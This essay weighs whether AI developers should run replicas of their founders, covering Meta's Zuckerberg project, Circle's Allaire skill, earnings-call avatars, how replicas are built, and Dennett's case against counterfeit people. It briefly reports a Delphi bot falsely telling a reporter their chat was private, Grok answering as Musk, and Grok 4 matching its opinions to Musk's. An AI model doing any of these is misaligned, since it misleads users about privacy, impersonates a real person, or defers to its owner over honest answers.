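# Should AI systems be permitted to simulate their own developers to colleagues and the public?

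## AI systems that speak as the people who built them

Several AI companies have made systems that speak as their founders or chief executives. These systems may answer in writing, in a synthetic copy of the person's voice, or through an animated face, and their audience may be employees, customers, investors or the public. In 2021 the chip maker Nvidia showed a small cartoon version of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, taking questions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been building a far more lifelike version of Mark Zuckerberg to talk to its staff. People disagree about whether companies should be free to do this. Some would leave the decision to the company and the person concerned, some would forbid it, and others would permit it under conditions such as consent and a clear notice to the audience.

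A *developer* here means a company that builds AI systems, together with its founders and staff. A *replica* is an AI system made to speak as a particular real person, and the *depicted person* is the human whose words, voice or face it copies. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) study a wider category they call "Manager Clone Agents", digital surrogates that learn from a manager's work communications and past decisions and then do managerial tasks on the manager's behalf. That category covers any manager at any firm. A developer's replica is a narrower and slightly odder case, because the depicted person may also run the company that trains it.

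A lifelike avatar on a video call is not a replica if the real person is present and controlling it. Meta showed such avatars for its VR glasses in September 2026, and Pero (2026), in *Meta's Unnerving Holograms Might Just Break Your Brain*, thought they might rival Apple's version. An assistant that fetches information for an executive without speaking as him is not a replica either. Zuckerberg also has such an assistant, and journalists have sometimes confused it with his replica.

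### Who makes it

An *official replica* is one that the depicted person's company runs or approves. The company chooses the source material, decides who may talk to the replica and can switch it off. The Zuckerberg project is an example.

Outsiders can also build a replica without asking, and for a well-known founder they need little help because years of interviews and keynotes are already online. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted an AI-generated video on Instagram to promote Muse, Meta's AI agent for consumers. It showed Wang, Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the chief executive of rival OpenAI, on a video call with Muse's mascot, with Altman dressed in a furry hooded suit and face paint. The post carried no clear notice that the footage was synthetic, according to gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026). The clip was not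 a replica, because nobody could hold a conversation with the Altman in it, but it shows a senior figure at one developer casually using a competitor's face in an advertisement. Making a version that can converse would mostly be a matter of effort.

Official and outside work can be hard to tell apart inside a single firm. Dara Khosrowshahi, chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, said on a podcast in early 2026 that his employees had built an AI clone of him, according to The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). Uber is not an AI developer in the sense used here, but the same thing could happen at one. Staff have the chief executive's memos and the tools to build a bot, and a few of them could have one working before anyone in charge approved it.

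An AI system can speak as its company's founder even when nobody set out to make a replica. In July 2025 a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about a contested episode in Musk's past. Grok replied in the first person, as though it were Musk, and screenshots of the reply spread. One plausible cause is that a model that has just read a person's first-person statements may carry the "I" over into its answer. Another fault from the same month suggests a closer tie between Grok and Musk. xAI said that Grok 4, when users asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said so that its answer would match, and the company changed the model's instructions. A ban on building replicas would not cover the first-person reply, because nobody had built one; that would require a rule about what a system may output.

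*Impersonation* means presenting a replica as the real person to someone who does not know it is a replica. It can occur in any of these cases, whether or not the person consented. A fraudster can do it with a stolen voice, and a company can do it with its founder's full agreement if it lets employees believe that the founder is on the call.

### How a replica is made

Executives make AI doubles of themselves by uploading their writings, keynote speeches, interviews and recordings of their meetings to start-ups such as Delphi and Tavus, which turn this material into chatbots, voice agents and video avatars (Axios, *Executives love to clone themselves*, 2025). Adam Dorrell, who runs a customer-survey software company called CustomerGauge, trained his double on about two million words, roughly the length of twenty novels. His case and several below come from a New York Times article by Sarah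 Kessler, which The Straits Times also ran as *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026).

Builders then use that material to steer a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Without steering, the model answers as a general-purpose assistant. Builders can make it answer more like one person through instructions, retrieval, further training, or a combination of these.

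Written instructions are the easiest way to make a model speak as a particular person. Before each conversation, the model receives a text that might tell it to speak as that person, answer briefly and never discuss the share price, and that might include twenty replies the person really wrote. The model itself does not change. Anyone with access to the text can rewrite it in a minute, and the replica changes at once.

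Retrieval lets the replica draw on an archive too big to paste in whole. Software cuts the archive into passages and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an employee asks about a hiring freeze, say, the software turns the question into a vector $q$ and compares it with each passage vector $p$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

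$$\cos\theta = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means a close match. The software gives the model the few best-matching passages, and the model uses them to write its answer. This lets a replica repeat what the person it simulates wrote only days earlier. If nobody has filtered the archive, the replica can also reveal a confidential message to the wrong employee.

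Further training, usually called fine-tuning, alters the model. The builder assembles pairs, each made of a message $c$ that the person received and the reply that the person sent, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real reply more probable. In symbols, if $w_t$ is the $t$-th fragment of the reply, training pushes down the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\,c)$$

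summed over all the pairs. Fine-tuning is good at catching manner: sentence length, pet words, the way someone says no. It is a less dependable way to store facts, and it is hard to undo. Deleting one embarrassing email from a retrieval archive takes a moment, whereas getting its influence out of a fine-tuned model generally means training again without it.

These methods don't establish what the person would think about a question he has never discussed. The model generates an answer that sounds like him, and how often that answer is wrong has to be measured.

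The builder adds sound with a *voice clone*, synthetic speech that copies a particular person's voice from recordings. A speech model extracts a compact description of the voice (its timbre, pitch and accent) and then reads any new text aloud in that voice. Commercial services can do this with a few minutes of clean audio, sometimes much less. Another model uses photographs or video of the person to generate lip, eye and head movements that match the speech. In a typical live conversation, the system recognises the question, writes the reply, speaks it and draws the face, in that order. Each stage adds delay, and pauses that are acceptable in a text chat seem unnatural when the user is watching a face.

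Most of this is now available off the shelf. Besides Delphi, there are HeyGen and Synthesia, which generate video avatars, and ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and was valued at $3.3 billion in a funding round listed by Hu and colleagues. An outsider can therefore use much the same tools as the company, but the company also has internal correspondence, studio-quality recordings and the help of the person depicted, who can correct the answers. A developer can also train the underlying model.

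### What varies from one replica to the next

Whether this should be permitted depends largely on who is depicted. A founder who controls the company can order a replica of himself and have it deleted whenever he wants, but a junior engineer can't. Staff do become involved, as when xAI asked employees to record their faces and voices to train its avatars. A founder's words also have more influence, since listeners tend to take them as the company's position.

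The audience matters about as much. Employees know the boss's habits and may notice when the replica gets him wrong, but they depend on him for their pay and may not want to argue with his likeness. Members of the public have less context and less at stake. Investors trade on what they hear. A replica can also be moved from one audience to another by changing its access settings, without rebuilding it.

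Hu and colleagues describe AI replicas of managers that range from symbolic clones, which reproduce a manager's presence, to functional delegates, which carry out tasks and make decisions without the manager stepping in. They ran six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers invented scenarios about such systems. The participants imagined four jobs for them: standing in at meetings, passing information between layers of the organisation, taking over routine work, and spreading the leader's guidance more widely. These uses were imagined by only 23 people, so they provide little evidence of how common any of them is. Eric Yuan, the founder and chief executive of the video-call company Zoom, has publicly said he foresees digital twins that attend meetings and make decisions for their owners, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Zoom CEO's Bizarre Plan for AI Clones in Meetings*.

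The line between talking and deciding is less clear in practice than on paper. Suppose a replica of the chief executive tells a product team that their idea seems weak, and the team drops it. Formally the replica only gave an opinion, but in effect it made a decision, and the chief executive may never learn of it.

Finally, a replica may or may not carry a *label*, a notice that the audience is dealing with an AI and not the person. A label can sit in the bot's name, appear once at the start or stay on screen throughout. With a label, listeners know what they are talking to, but not whether its answers are right. The Axios reporter who wrote about executive clones knew she was chatting with a bot when she tried the one that Dara Ljadjevardian, Delphi's co-founder and chief executive, links to in his email signature. She asked whether Ljadjevardian could read their conversation, and the bot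 answered that it was private. Ljadjevardian then told her that he could read it and that the wrong answer was probably due to a bug. By contrast, Grok's reply as Musk was written in Musk's first person, even though the account was plainly named Grok.

### Meta's Zuckerberg

The fullest public account of an official replica at a large developer is a Financial Times report of 13 April 2026, which other papers also carried. According to The Irish Times' version, *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), Meta had been working on photorealistic 3D characters that people could talk to in real time, and had recently begun to prioritize a Zuckerberg character. The company was training it on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about company strategy, and planned to use his voice and pictures of him too. Zuckerberg was helping to train and test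 it himself.

The replica could offer employees conversation and feedback. The stated aim was that they "might feel more connected to the founder through interactions with it". Meta had about 79,000 employees at the time, according to The Next Web, so very few could expect to talk to the founder himself. Meta also had a commercial motive, since influencers and creators might one day get replicas of their own if the experiment worked.

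All of this comes from unnamed people. Four described the work on photorealistic characters, and three said the Zuckerberg character had become a priority. The project's aim, the use of his strategic thinking and his personal part in the testing each rest on one person's account. The effort was at an early stage, so the April description may not match a finished product. It was not reported whether the replica would have carried a label or kept a record of what employees told it.

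Meta had tried AI characters before. In September 2023 it launched chatbots with the faces of celebrities such as Snoop Dogg, Tom Brady and Naomi Osaka, who had licensed their likenesses. Those characters mostly went by invented names and so did not claim to be the celebrities. Meta dropped them in the summer of 2024 for lack of interest. It later let creators build AI versions of themselves to chat with fans, had problems with sexualised characters that users had made, and restricted teenagers' access from January 2026. An earlier digital Zuckerberg, the 2022 avatar for the company's virtual world, was criticised for its looks, according to Computing's *Meta developing AI version of Mark Zuckerberg for employee interactions*.

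The replica is separate from Zuckerberg's "CEO agent", which the Wall Street Journal had reported on in March 2026. Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO* reproduces a passage of that report, which describes a tool that gets Zuckerberg answers he would otherwise have to go through layers of people to get. The agent brings information up to Zuckerberg, while the replica would speak as him to others. A company that ran both could in principle have its chief executive and staff exchange views at length without ever meeting.

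As far as press coverage shows, by early December 2026 Meta had neither released the Zuckerberg replica to its staff nor announced that it had dropped it. By September Zuckerberg was using the CEO agent, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* (Julio Ottino and Uzzi, 2026). Over the summer Meta had also retreated from the boldest version of Project OT, a plan to give AI agents much of the work of thousands of employees. Internal documents show that employees rebelled and that the technology disappointed, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). That makes it awkward to offer the same employees an artificial boss to feel connected to, though no public evidence links the revolt to the lack of news about the replica.

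Meanwhile, the technical obstacle has shrunk. In April the company was struggling to scale its photorealistic characters because realism without a lag took so much computing power. On 6 November it gave American users of Muse live voice conversation with an animated character of their own design, whose expression changes as it talks. 凤凰网's *能和Muse打视频电话了！网友整活，自建动态虚拟形象、让AI角色扮演* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the release. Some users found that the character repeated itself after an interruption or cut in before they had finished. Wang had his own character, a white puppy in a green coat, play a boss who had called him in for posting too many memes. Cartoon animals are easier to animate than a convincing likeness of Zuckerberg, so the release doesn't prove that Meta could now run the replica for its whole staff, but it does make a purely technical explanation for the delay less convincing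 than it would have been in the spring.

### Other cases

Nvidia's replica of Huang came first and was the least likely to fool anyone, because its toy-like appearance made clear that it was not him. Huang presented it at the company's conference in November 2021 to demonstrate Omniverse Avatar, Nvidia's software for building talking characters. The figure answered colleagues' questions on subjects such as climate science and biology in a synthetic version of his voice.

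Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, released a much closer likeness in April 2024. "Reid AI" ran on an OpenAI model and drew on two decades of his books, speeches and podcasts. Outside suppliers provided its cloned voice and video avatar. Hoffman published videos of himself interviewing it. He counts as a developer because he also co-founded Inflection AI, but Reid AI was his own venture and was not used to give orders to anyone's staff.

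In the same month, JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that also builds language models, had an AI avatar of its founder, Richard Liu, host shopping livestreams. The company openly presented the avatar as a digital human. Both it and the Zuckerberg project are official replicas of a founder, but they are very different because the Liu avatar was used to sell goods to the general public.

Yuan used an AI double of himself to address investors on one of Zoom's first-quarter earnings calls, Fortune (2026) reports. It delivered prepared remarks and told listeners that it was an avatar. Sebastian Siemiatkowski of the payments company Klarna, which is not an AI developer, had an AI double present results in a video. Such doubles read a script, so the risk of an invented answer is small, but it would grow if a company let one take questions. In 2025, Otter, which makes AI software for transcribing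 meetings, had a prototype meant eventually to answer questions and join the discussion in place of the company's chief executive, Sam Liang.

The best-described replica that a chief executive has opened to a whole workforce comes from outside AI development. Jeremy Allaire runs Circle, which issues stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks an ordinary currency. According to Kessler's article, he trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, his public writing and internal communications, at first to help him draft texts. He thought it captured his way of thinking well, so he opened it to the company's more than 1,000 employees. They can try out an idea on the "Jeremy Allaire skill" before they bring it to him, and he describes it as available to anyone "who wants to have a dialogue with me".

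Allaire built it with Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic uses "skill" for a folder of instructions and reference files that Claude loads when a task calls for them, so Allaire's double probably relies on instructions and stored texts rather than further training. Much of the case also applies to AI developers. The raw material is internal correspondence, the audience works for the person depicted, and a private drafting aid became a company-wide channel because one man was impressed by it. But Allaire has less control over the model than a developer would. Circle rents Claude from Anthropic, which has its own rules about what the model may do, and Allaire can't retrain it to suit himself, whereas Zuckerberg's company writes its own rules and trains its own models.

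## The case for permitting it

Jeremy Allaire gave Circle's staff access to his AI replica so that all of them could talk to it, since he could not meet them all himself. Other executives describe a replica as one more way of expressing themselves, and some people in the AI business think leaders should use the tools they urge everyone else to use. These reasons support leaving the decision to the company and the person depicted. Fraud and defamation laws would still apply, but nobody would need special permission to make a replica of themselves.

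### Speaking through a machine

The argument from self-expression goes like this:

1. A person may choose how to put his views to others, with whatever tools and helpers he likes.
2. A replica that he commissioned, and that draws on his own words, is a tool of this kind.
3. So he may speak through a replica, provided he wrongs nobody by doing it.

Dara Ladjevardian, whose company Delphi sells replicas, defends the second premise by comparing them to books and paintings. "It's just a new kind of artefact of your mind," he says in the Straits Times article. The philosopher Peter Singer, who does not build AI, takes a similar view of a chatbot of himself. In *Introducing Peter Singer AI*, he presents it as a way to make his ideas available through conversation, in which it also asks the user questions.

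In *Reid Hoffman meets his AI twin*, Hoffman (2024) says he made Reid AI partly to see how it might challenge him. According to TechRound, it has delivered some of the more than 75 speeches he has given since 2024. Eric Yuan of Zoom wants to send a digital version of himself to a meeting "so I can go to the beach". A defender need not find that motive noble to think it should be allowed, since people may spend their time as they please.

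The comparison with a book is imperfect because an author reads every sentence before publication, while a replica answers questions without the depicted person there to check its answers. The argument also covers only people who want a replica, so it doesn't justify an outsider copying Sam Altman or a company using an engineer's face without consent.

Philosophers who have written about replicas tend to stop short of permitting them generally. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed a principle for when making one is acceptable, but in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher calls the risks significant and hard to mitigate. He declined to make a double of himself, according to the notes to the Pondering AI podcast episode *Technical Morality with John Danaher*. In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations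 of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) see real value in uses such as education and advocacy, but want each use judged in its own setting.

### Reaching people the founder can't

Small (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Can't Sit Down and Talk to All 79,000 Meta Employees*, states the problem in the title. Ten minutes with each of them would take about 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full working days. The argument from access starts there:

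1. Many employees and users would gain from talking to a founder who has no time for them.
2. A replica can hold all those conversations, at any hour.
3. The conversations give people a worthwhile part of what the founder would have given them.
4. So a ban would take something useful away from a great many people.

The second premise is well supported. The chatbot of Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast about product management, has about 100 conversations a day. A marketing executive at the storage company Wasabi used a video avatar to address the Tokyo sales team in Japanese. MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* quotes Richard Skellett of Bloor Research, who calls his text-based twin "100 times faster than me" and has it answer questions around the clock. SHRM, a professional body for human-resources staff, lists consistent messages and reach across time zones among the attractions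 of such twins. None of these examples comes from a company that builds AI models, but simulations would extend the reach of that company's staff in the same way.

Evidence on the third premise is mixed. Harvard Business School lets students in an online boot camp practise their pitches on video avatars of its professors, and Elise Bates, who runs the programme, values the chance to rehearse before facing a real investor. The executive coach Alisa Cohn refers people who can't afford her fee to her double. But when Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at the same school, offered his double for student meetings, it went badly because, he said, "They actually want to meet me." The difference may be that Shipley's students had some hope of meeting him, while most of Cohn's callers had little hope of meeting her. If so, a replica works best for people who are unlikely to meet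 the real person, as is the case for most of Meta's staff.

A simulation can also reduce access to the real person. During a round of budget cuts at Klarna, its marketing chief, David Sandström, gave employees a number to call where a voice like his would listen, apologise and take the blame. "I just didn't want to hear the whining," he said, according to Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?*. Klarna is not an AI developer, but a founder at one could do the same.

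Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud company Box, told Axios that he probably wouldn't clone himself, and that Box was working instead on agents that hold a whole company's knowledge. An employee can learn the product strategy without seeing the founder's face, so defenders of replicas have to show that the likeness adds something. Meta hoped it would give employees a feeling of connection, and only their reactions can show whether it does.

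### Trying it on themselves

The self-testing argument applies to developers in particular:

1. A company that sells replicas should look for their faults before its customers suffer from them.
2. Its own founder is a good subject, because he knows what he would have said and the embarrassment falls on him.
3. So developers should be free to copy their founders, and perhaps ought to.

The argument fits Meta well because the company hopes to offer replicas to creators if Zuckerberg's replica succeeds. Axios adds that executives who let AI stand in for their own knowledge show that they believe in the tools they require their employees to use.

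The test of Ladjevardian's own bot exposed a fault, but an outside reporter found it, after the bot wrongly told her that their chat was private. A replica's users take part in the experiment along with the founder, and employees may not feel free to decline. The argument is good support for a trial among volunteers, but much weaker support for a permanent channel to the whole workforce. A founder is also unusually easy to copy, so a good result with him may not carry over to an ordinary customer.

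### Ghostwriters, press officers and the autopen

Defenders can point out that leaders have long let others speak for them. In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature…* (2005), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a president may have a subordinate put his signature on a bill, including by autopen, a machine that signs an official's name. The office relied on an old common-law rule. In 1701 an English chief justice held that a man could authorise someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in his name, with the same effect as if he had done it himself. But the office stressed that the president could not delegate the decision to approve the bill.

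A replica that reads out a script fits both this model and that of the recorded message, because the person has decided the words beforehand. Sam Sidhu runs Customers Bank, an American lender that uses AI but does not develop it. *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead the…* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Sidhu's replica delivered his prepared remarks to analysts, and that he told them so 30 minutes into the call. The analogy justifies using a replica to deliver the remarks, but not waiting half an hour to disclose it. By the definition used here, the replica was impersonating Sidhu until he told the analysts, even if he had approved every word.

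Ghostwriters write new sentences, sometimes a whole book, in the first person as someone else. The client can read the words before they go out, and adopts them by publishing them. Allaire's double worked like this while it only drafted for him. Once employees could talk to it directly, he no longer saw its words first. *Delegating (or not) to machines*, by Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, similarly distinguishes AI that helps leaders write messages they will deliver themselves from AI that talks to people on their behalf.

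The defenders' best analogy is the press officer, who answers questions on the spot in words her boss hasn't seen, and nobody minds. But she speaks under her own name, so a journalist knows that someone else is talking and can ask whether the boss really holds that view. She can also offer to check. A replica removes that distinction by speaking as the boss in the first person. Singer's bot used the first person in some answers, but when the philosopher Nigel Warburton asked whether it had ever eaten meat, it replied about Singer in the third person. Warburton wrote in The New World that he could not tell whether it was impersonating Singer or commenting on him. A bot that always used the third person would make a decent press officer, but it would hardly be a replica.

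None of these stand-ins makes new first-person statements that the person has never read. A defender can still appeal to general authority. Agents have long made agreements that their principals did not read, and early American courts treated a principal's name signed by an authorised agent as the principal's own signature. On that model, the founder approves the replica once and accepts whatever it says afterwards.

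Häyry (2025), in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, describes interviewing Singer's bot and then asking Singer about its answers. BMJ's *Is that what I think like?* (2025) reports that Singer thought the bot got nothing really wrong, though both men found it less confrontational than he is. Warburton found it more hectoring. Even someone who is satisfied with his replica may be held responsible for a temperament that isn't his. He could read the transcripts afterwards, but at Rachitsky's 100 conversations a day, that would be a job in itself. As a replica reaches more people, the access argument gets stronger, but anyone checking its output can cover less of it.

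### Do leaders want replicas?

The executives quoted above are a poor sample. Most of them chose to make a replica, and several have a stake in the business: Ladjevardian sells replicas, Yuan runs a company that wants to automate meetings, and Rachitsky advises Delphi. In July 2026, Roshni Raveendhran, of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, published with Arthur Jago, Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast four studies of more ordinary leaders. The studies had 2,507 participants in all, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting the data.

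In the first study, 206 managers at American organisations imagined that their company offered an AI assistant to collect feedback from their direct reports. On average they would have used it 44% of the time, a small but statistically reliable difference from the midpoint of 50%. About one in six would not use it at all, so most were willing to use it at least sometimes. Asked when and why they would not use it, 53% cited showing care for their staff and 28% cited keeping control.

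Raveendhran and colleagues tested those two motives by asking 1,199 American adults, nearly all employed but not necessarily managers, to imagine running a team of 20. Each read an AI-written email to a subordinate who felt overwhelmed. Those who saw a warm email would have used the assistant 32% of the time, and those who saw a distant one 22%. The figure was 29% for those told that the assistant was fully customisable and 24% for those told that managers could not fully control it.

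Managers' reluctance may partly be a dislike of delegating conversations to anyone. Another 302 managers considered handing routine team messages either to an AI assistant or to a human one. They would have used the AI 41% of the time and the human 49%. They expected the AI to show less care, but their sense of control was about the same with both. So part of the reluctance concerns AI specifically, but again the difference is modest.

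The effect was much larger in the last study. After 201 managers rated six topics in a pretest, another 599 were told they would each lead a small online team. For each topic, they chose whether to ask for feedback in person or have an AI assistant call each member on Zoom. They gave the AI 71% of the operational topics, such as deadlines and task allocation, but only 31% of the sensitive ones (bullying, verbal aggression and mistreatment over someone's identity). The teams did not exist, but the managers were meant to believe they did, so their choices are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question.

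These results are consistent with leaders gladly handing routine matters to AI, but they undercut any claim that leaders in general are eager to have it talk to their staff about everything. It is less certain how far the results apply to replicas, because the assistants did not have the manager's face or voice, the managers knew that subordinates would be told about the AI, and someone with 20 direct reports is not in Zuckerberg's position. A leader might feel that using his likeness showed more care than using an assistant that was plainly a machine, or he might think it was worse.

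The right to use a replica also doesn't depend on how many leaders want one. A defender could welcome the findings, since leaders who already handle painful conversations themselves don't need a rule requiring it. Sandström is an awkward counterexample, because anger over budget cuts is among the most sensitive subjects in an office. The effect of the warm email is also a problem for the defender, because if a caring tone makes managers more willing to delegate, a replica that apologises in the boss's voice may weaken the restraint the defender relies on.

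### What should follow if the defenders are right

The self-expression argument implies that depicted people will be willing, and that those who refuse or change their minds will lose nothing. That is easy to believe of a founder who controls the company, but harder to assume at Bloor Research, which according to MPA now offers every new employee a digital double as standard. Pressure on staff to accept one would count against leaving the matter to private choice.

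If the access argument is right, people who know they are talking to a replica will still find it useful, keep using it, and trust the founder no less. If use drops sharply once the novelty wears off, or if employees start to doubt the founder's genuine messages, the benefit is smaller than expected.

Defenders must hold that an official replica adds little to the fraud criminals can already commit using public recordings of a well-known founder. They would be wrong if scams worked more often at companies whose staff were used to hearing from an AI version of their boss.

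Defenders predict that oversight will improve, or at least not suffer. They expect more employees to get their ideas and objections to the people in charge, and they expect the founder to hear about the replica's mistakes and correct them. If complaints reach the replica but go no further, as Sandström seems to have intended, this prediction has failed.

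## The case for forbidding it

A ban would have stopped David Sandström from referring Klarna's unhappy staff to a synthetic version of himself, but hardly anyone has argued for banning replicas of executives specifically. The best-known argument for prohibition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and concerns the much larger class of machines that can pass for people.

### Counterfeit people

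In a May 2023 essay in The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared humanlike machines to forged banknotes. Governments punish forgery harshly because it undermines the trust on which society depends. Dennett wrote that AI now lets anybody make "counterfeit people", which he called "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reprints the central passages.

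The harm Dennett predicted builds up in stages. People tend to attribute beliefs and intentions to anything that talks like a person. Machines can exploit that habit, so people have to start checking whether they are dealing with a human, and eventually they may be unable to tell. The companies and governments that own the machines can use them to promote whatever views suit their interests. Some people will be fooled and others will stop paying attention, leaving democracy without the informed citizens whose consent it needs. In another post on Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher separates these predictions from the moral principle Dennett relies on, which is that the law should forbid, and severely punish, whatever puts democracy or freedom at risk. Someone could accept that principle but doubt the predictions.

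Dennett wanted laws against making counterfeit people and against "passing along" ones that others had made. He also proposed a safeguard modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings that stops many photocopiers from copying banknotes. Synthetic people would carry a comparable mark, and phones, computers and televisions would detect it and show a warning. Anyone who disabled the mark would face "horrific penalties", and companies would be liable for misuse of their products and of anything those products produced.

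### Is a labelled replica a counterfeit?

A clearly labelled replica of a person is probably not a counterfeit under Dennett's own comparison with money. Central banks print sample notes marked SPECIMEN, and nobody calls them forgers, because such a note can't pass as money. A Zuckerberg replica with a permanent on-screen notice couldn't easily pass as Zuckerberg either. The watermark scheme seems to support the same conclusion, since it is meant to stop synthetic people from passing as real ones.

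Dennett had also cooperated in making a replica of himself. In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on his writings. They trained one pilot version on 13 books and 185 articles, and its better answers were nearly as good as a first-year student's essay on Dennett. They asked a larger version four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could have conscious experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. Danaher reports that in a later test Dennett and the model each answered ten philosophical questions, and experts on his work told the answers apart more often than chance but were sometimes fooled.

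Danaher suspects that this experience contributed to Dennett's unease. Strasser and colleagues had themselves warned that readers might mistake the model's output for the author's own. A label doesn't remove that risk, because anyone can copy an answer from a chat window or clip a video and share it without the label.

Supporters of prohibition can add that labelling a simulation may leave much of its influence intact, because a familiar face may still sway someone who knows it is synthetic. Dennett's argument starts from people's habit of responding to humanlike behaviour, and that habit may persist even when they know the behaviour isn't coming from a person.

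Official replicas are better compared to coins debased by the sovereign than to forged banknotes. In a blog comment that Danaher discusses, Tim Worstall distinguished coins made with cheap metal, which damaged trust in the currency, from coins made by someone other than the sovereign, which mainly threatened the sovereign's power. Danaher points out that sovereigns often debased their own coins to pay for wars. An official replica also comes from the right source, so it isn't a forgery, but if it gives careless answers in the founder's name, people have reason to value his real statements less.

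Karpus and Strasser suggest that in some circumstances people should regard a replica as a genuine extension of the person. They start from the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological continuity matters more than strict identity. On this view, a good enough replica may not be a counterfeit, but a founder who defends his replica this way can hardly disown its mistakes.

Some of Dennett's readers thought he had contradicted himself by calling a convincing machine a counterfeit, because he had long argued that a system really has beliefs if crediting it with them is a reliable way to predict its behaviour. Danaher rejects this objection. He argues that having beliefs isn't enough to make something a person, and that a huge supply of persuasive agents under one company's control would be dangerous even if they were people. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*,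 called Dennett's essay alarmist, and Danaher associates him with a different objection, that democracy requires the consent of the governed but doesn't require them to be well informed.

Danaher suspects that educated people dislike such machines partly because AI erodes the advantage their education gave them. He admits that this does not refute Dennett's other fears. His explanation also fits founders' replicas poorly, since a ban on those would take a privilege away from some of the most powerful people in the economy. The social scientist Julie Carpenter made a related complaint to Axios, saying that workers worry about being replaced while chief executives think themselves so special that they "need multiples of themselves".

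Still, a labelled replica that discusses product plans with Meta's engineers has little to do with the collapse of democracy, so a case for banning it has to rest on more immediate concerns.

### The people who are supposed to answer

A developer builds the system, earns money when people trust it, and employs the people whom staff, reporters and regulators question when it goes wrong. If the system appears with the founder's face and voice, it gains credibility from one of the people meant to answer for it. This conflict of interest is stronger at a developer than at other companies. Anthropic, whose model runs Jeremy Allaire's double, has no particular reason to make Allaire look good, whereas Meta controls the model that would speak as Zuckerberg.

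The founders' prominence makes this worse. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a papal message on communication, Leo XIV (2026) objects that a handful of companies control AI and remarks that their founders were recently featured as "Person of the Year 2025". Most of Dennett's counterfeits would hide the powerful behind invented people. A founder's replica makes it clear whose interests are involved, but it also gives the system the benefit of the founder's reputation.

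Dara Ladjevardian's bot wrongly assured the Axios reporter that their chat was private. It was answering a question about the conduct of its own developer. This is a single, small example, but a customer would have had some reason to believe an answer given in Ladjevardian's name, since he should know whether the chats were private.

The argument combines claims about facts with claims about values, and they are not equally secure.

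| Premise | Kind | How secure it is |
|---|---|---|
| The developer profits when people trust its systems | Fact | Hardly disputed |
| The developer can shape what its replica says about the company | Fact | Plainly true, though it may not use the power |
| Listeners give the replica some of the trust they have in the founder | Fact | Needs experiments, and may fail where staff distrust the founder |
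| People who must answer for a product should not have the product answer for them | Value | Widely attractive, but people already accept press officers |
| Labels and outside checks would leave too much of the risk in place | Both | The weakest step, because it depends on how well they work and how much risk is too much |

A company spokesman has a conflict of interest too, and listeners know to discount what he says. But he can refuse to lie, resign, or testify later about who told him what to say. A developer that replaces him with a replica no longer faces those risks.

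ChatGPT already answers questions about OpenAI without a founder's face, and few people want to forbid that, so opponents' case for a special ban depends on how much the face and voice add. Their case also doesn't apply to every use of a replica. If a designer asks the Zuckerberg replica what Zuckerberg usually dislikes in a menu, the answer doesn't help anyone escape accountability. A rule that kept replicas from discussing safety failures, layoffs and the company's handling of data would address most of the concern and still allow uses like this.

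### Who bears the cost of confusion

*AI, Earnings Calls, and the Limits of Automation*, a post by the investor-relations firm Inderes, contains the clearest version of the argument that a simulation saves the person simulated a little trouble and puts the audience at risk. A chief executive who can't present the results can admit it, send another executive or issue a written statement. These options are all easy, and none of them misleads anyone. If he sends an avatar instead, he saves some time, but investors risk misjudging him.

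Simulating an executive may save little time. Sam Sidhu, chief executive of Customers Bank, which does not develop AI, had a clone deliver his prepared remarks on a call with analysts. This spared him at most half an hour of reading aloud. He told the analysts only after the clone had finished, referring to "the prepared remarks you heard on my behalf today" (HR Grapevine, 2026). Analysts listen partly for a chief executive's composure and conviction, but the delivery they had heard was the clone's.

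Inderes objects to an executive's avatar on an earnings call even when the company discloses it from the start, because investors came to judge the executive, who isn't there. Its main example is Eric Yuan of Zoom, who in 2025 used an avatar on a third consecutive earnings call and said that it freed up a lot of his time. Inderes guesses that he wanted to show off the technology. A company that sells such tools has that extra reason to use one, which has little to do with what investors need.

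The harm among employees would be harder to see. An opinion piece in City AM predicts that staff will confuse a chief executive's clone with the chief executive, leading to inconsistent decisions and duplicated work. If one in a hundred of the daily conversations with Lenny Rachitsky's clone left somebody with a wrong idea of what he thinks, that would be one person a day, and he would probably hear about very few of them.

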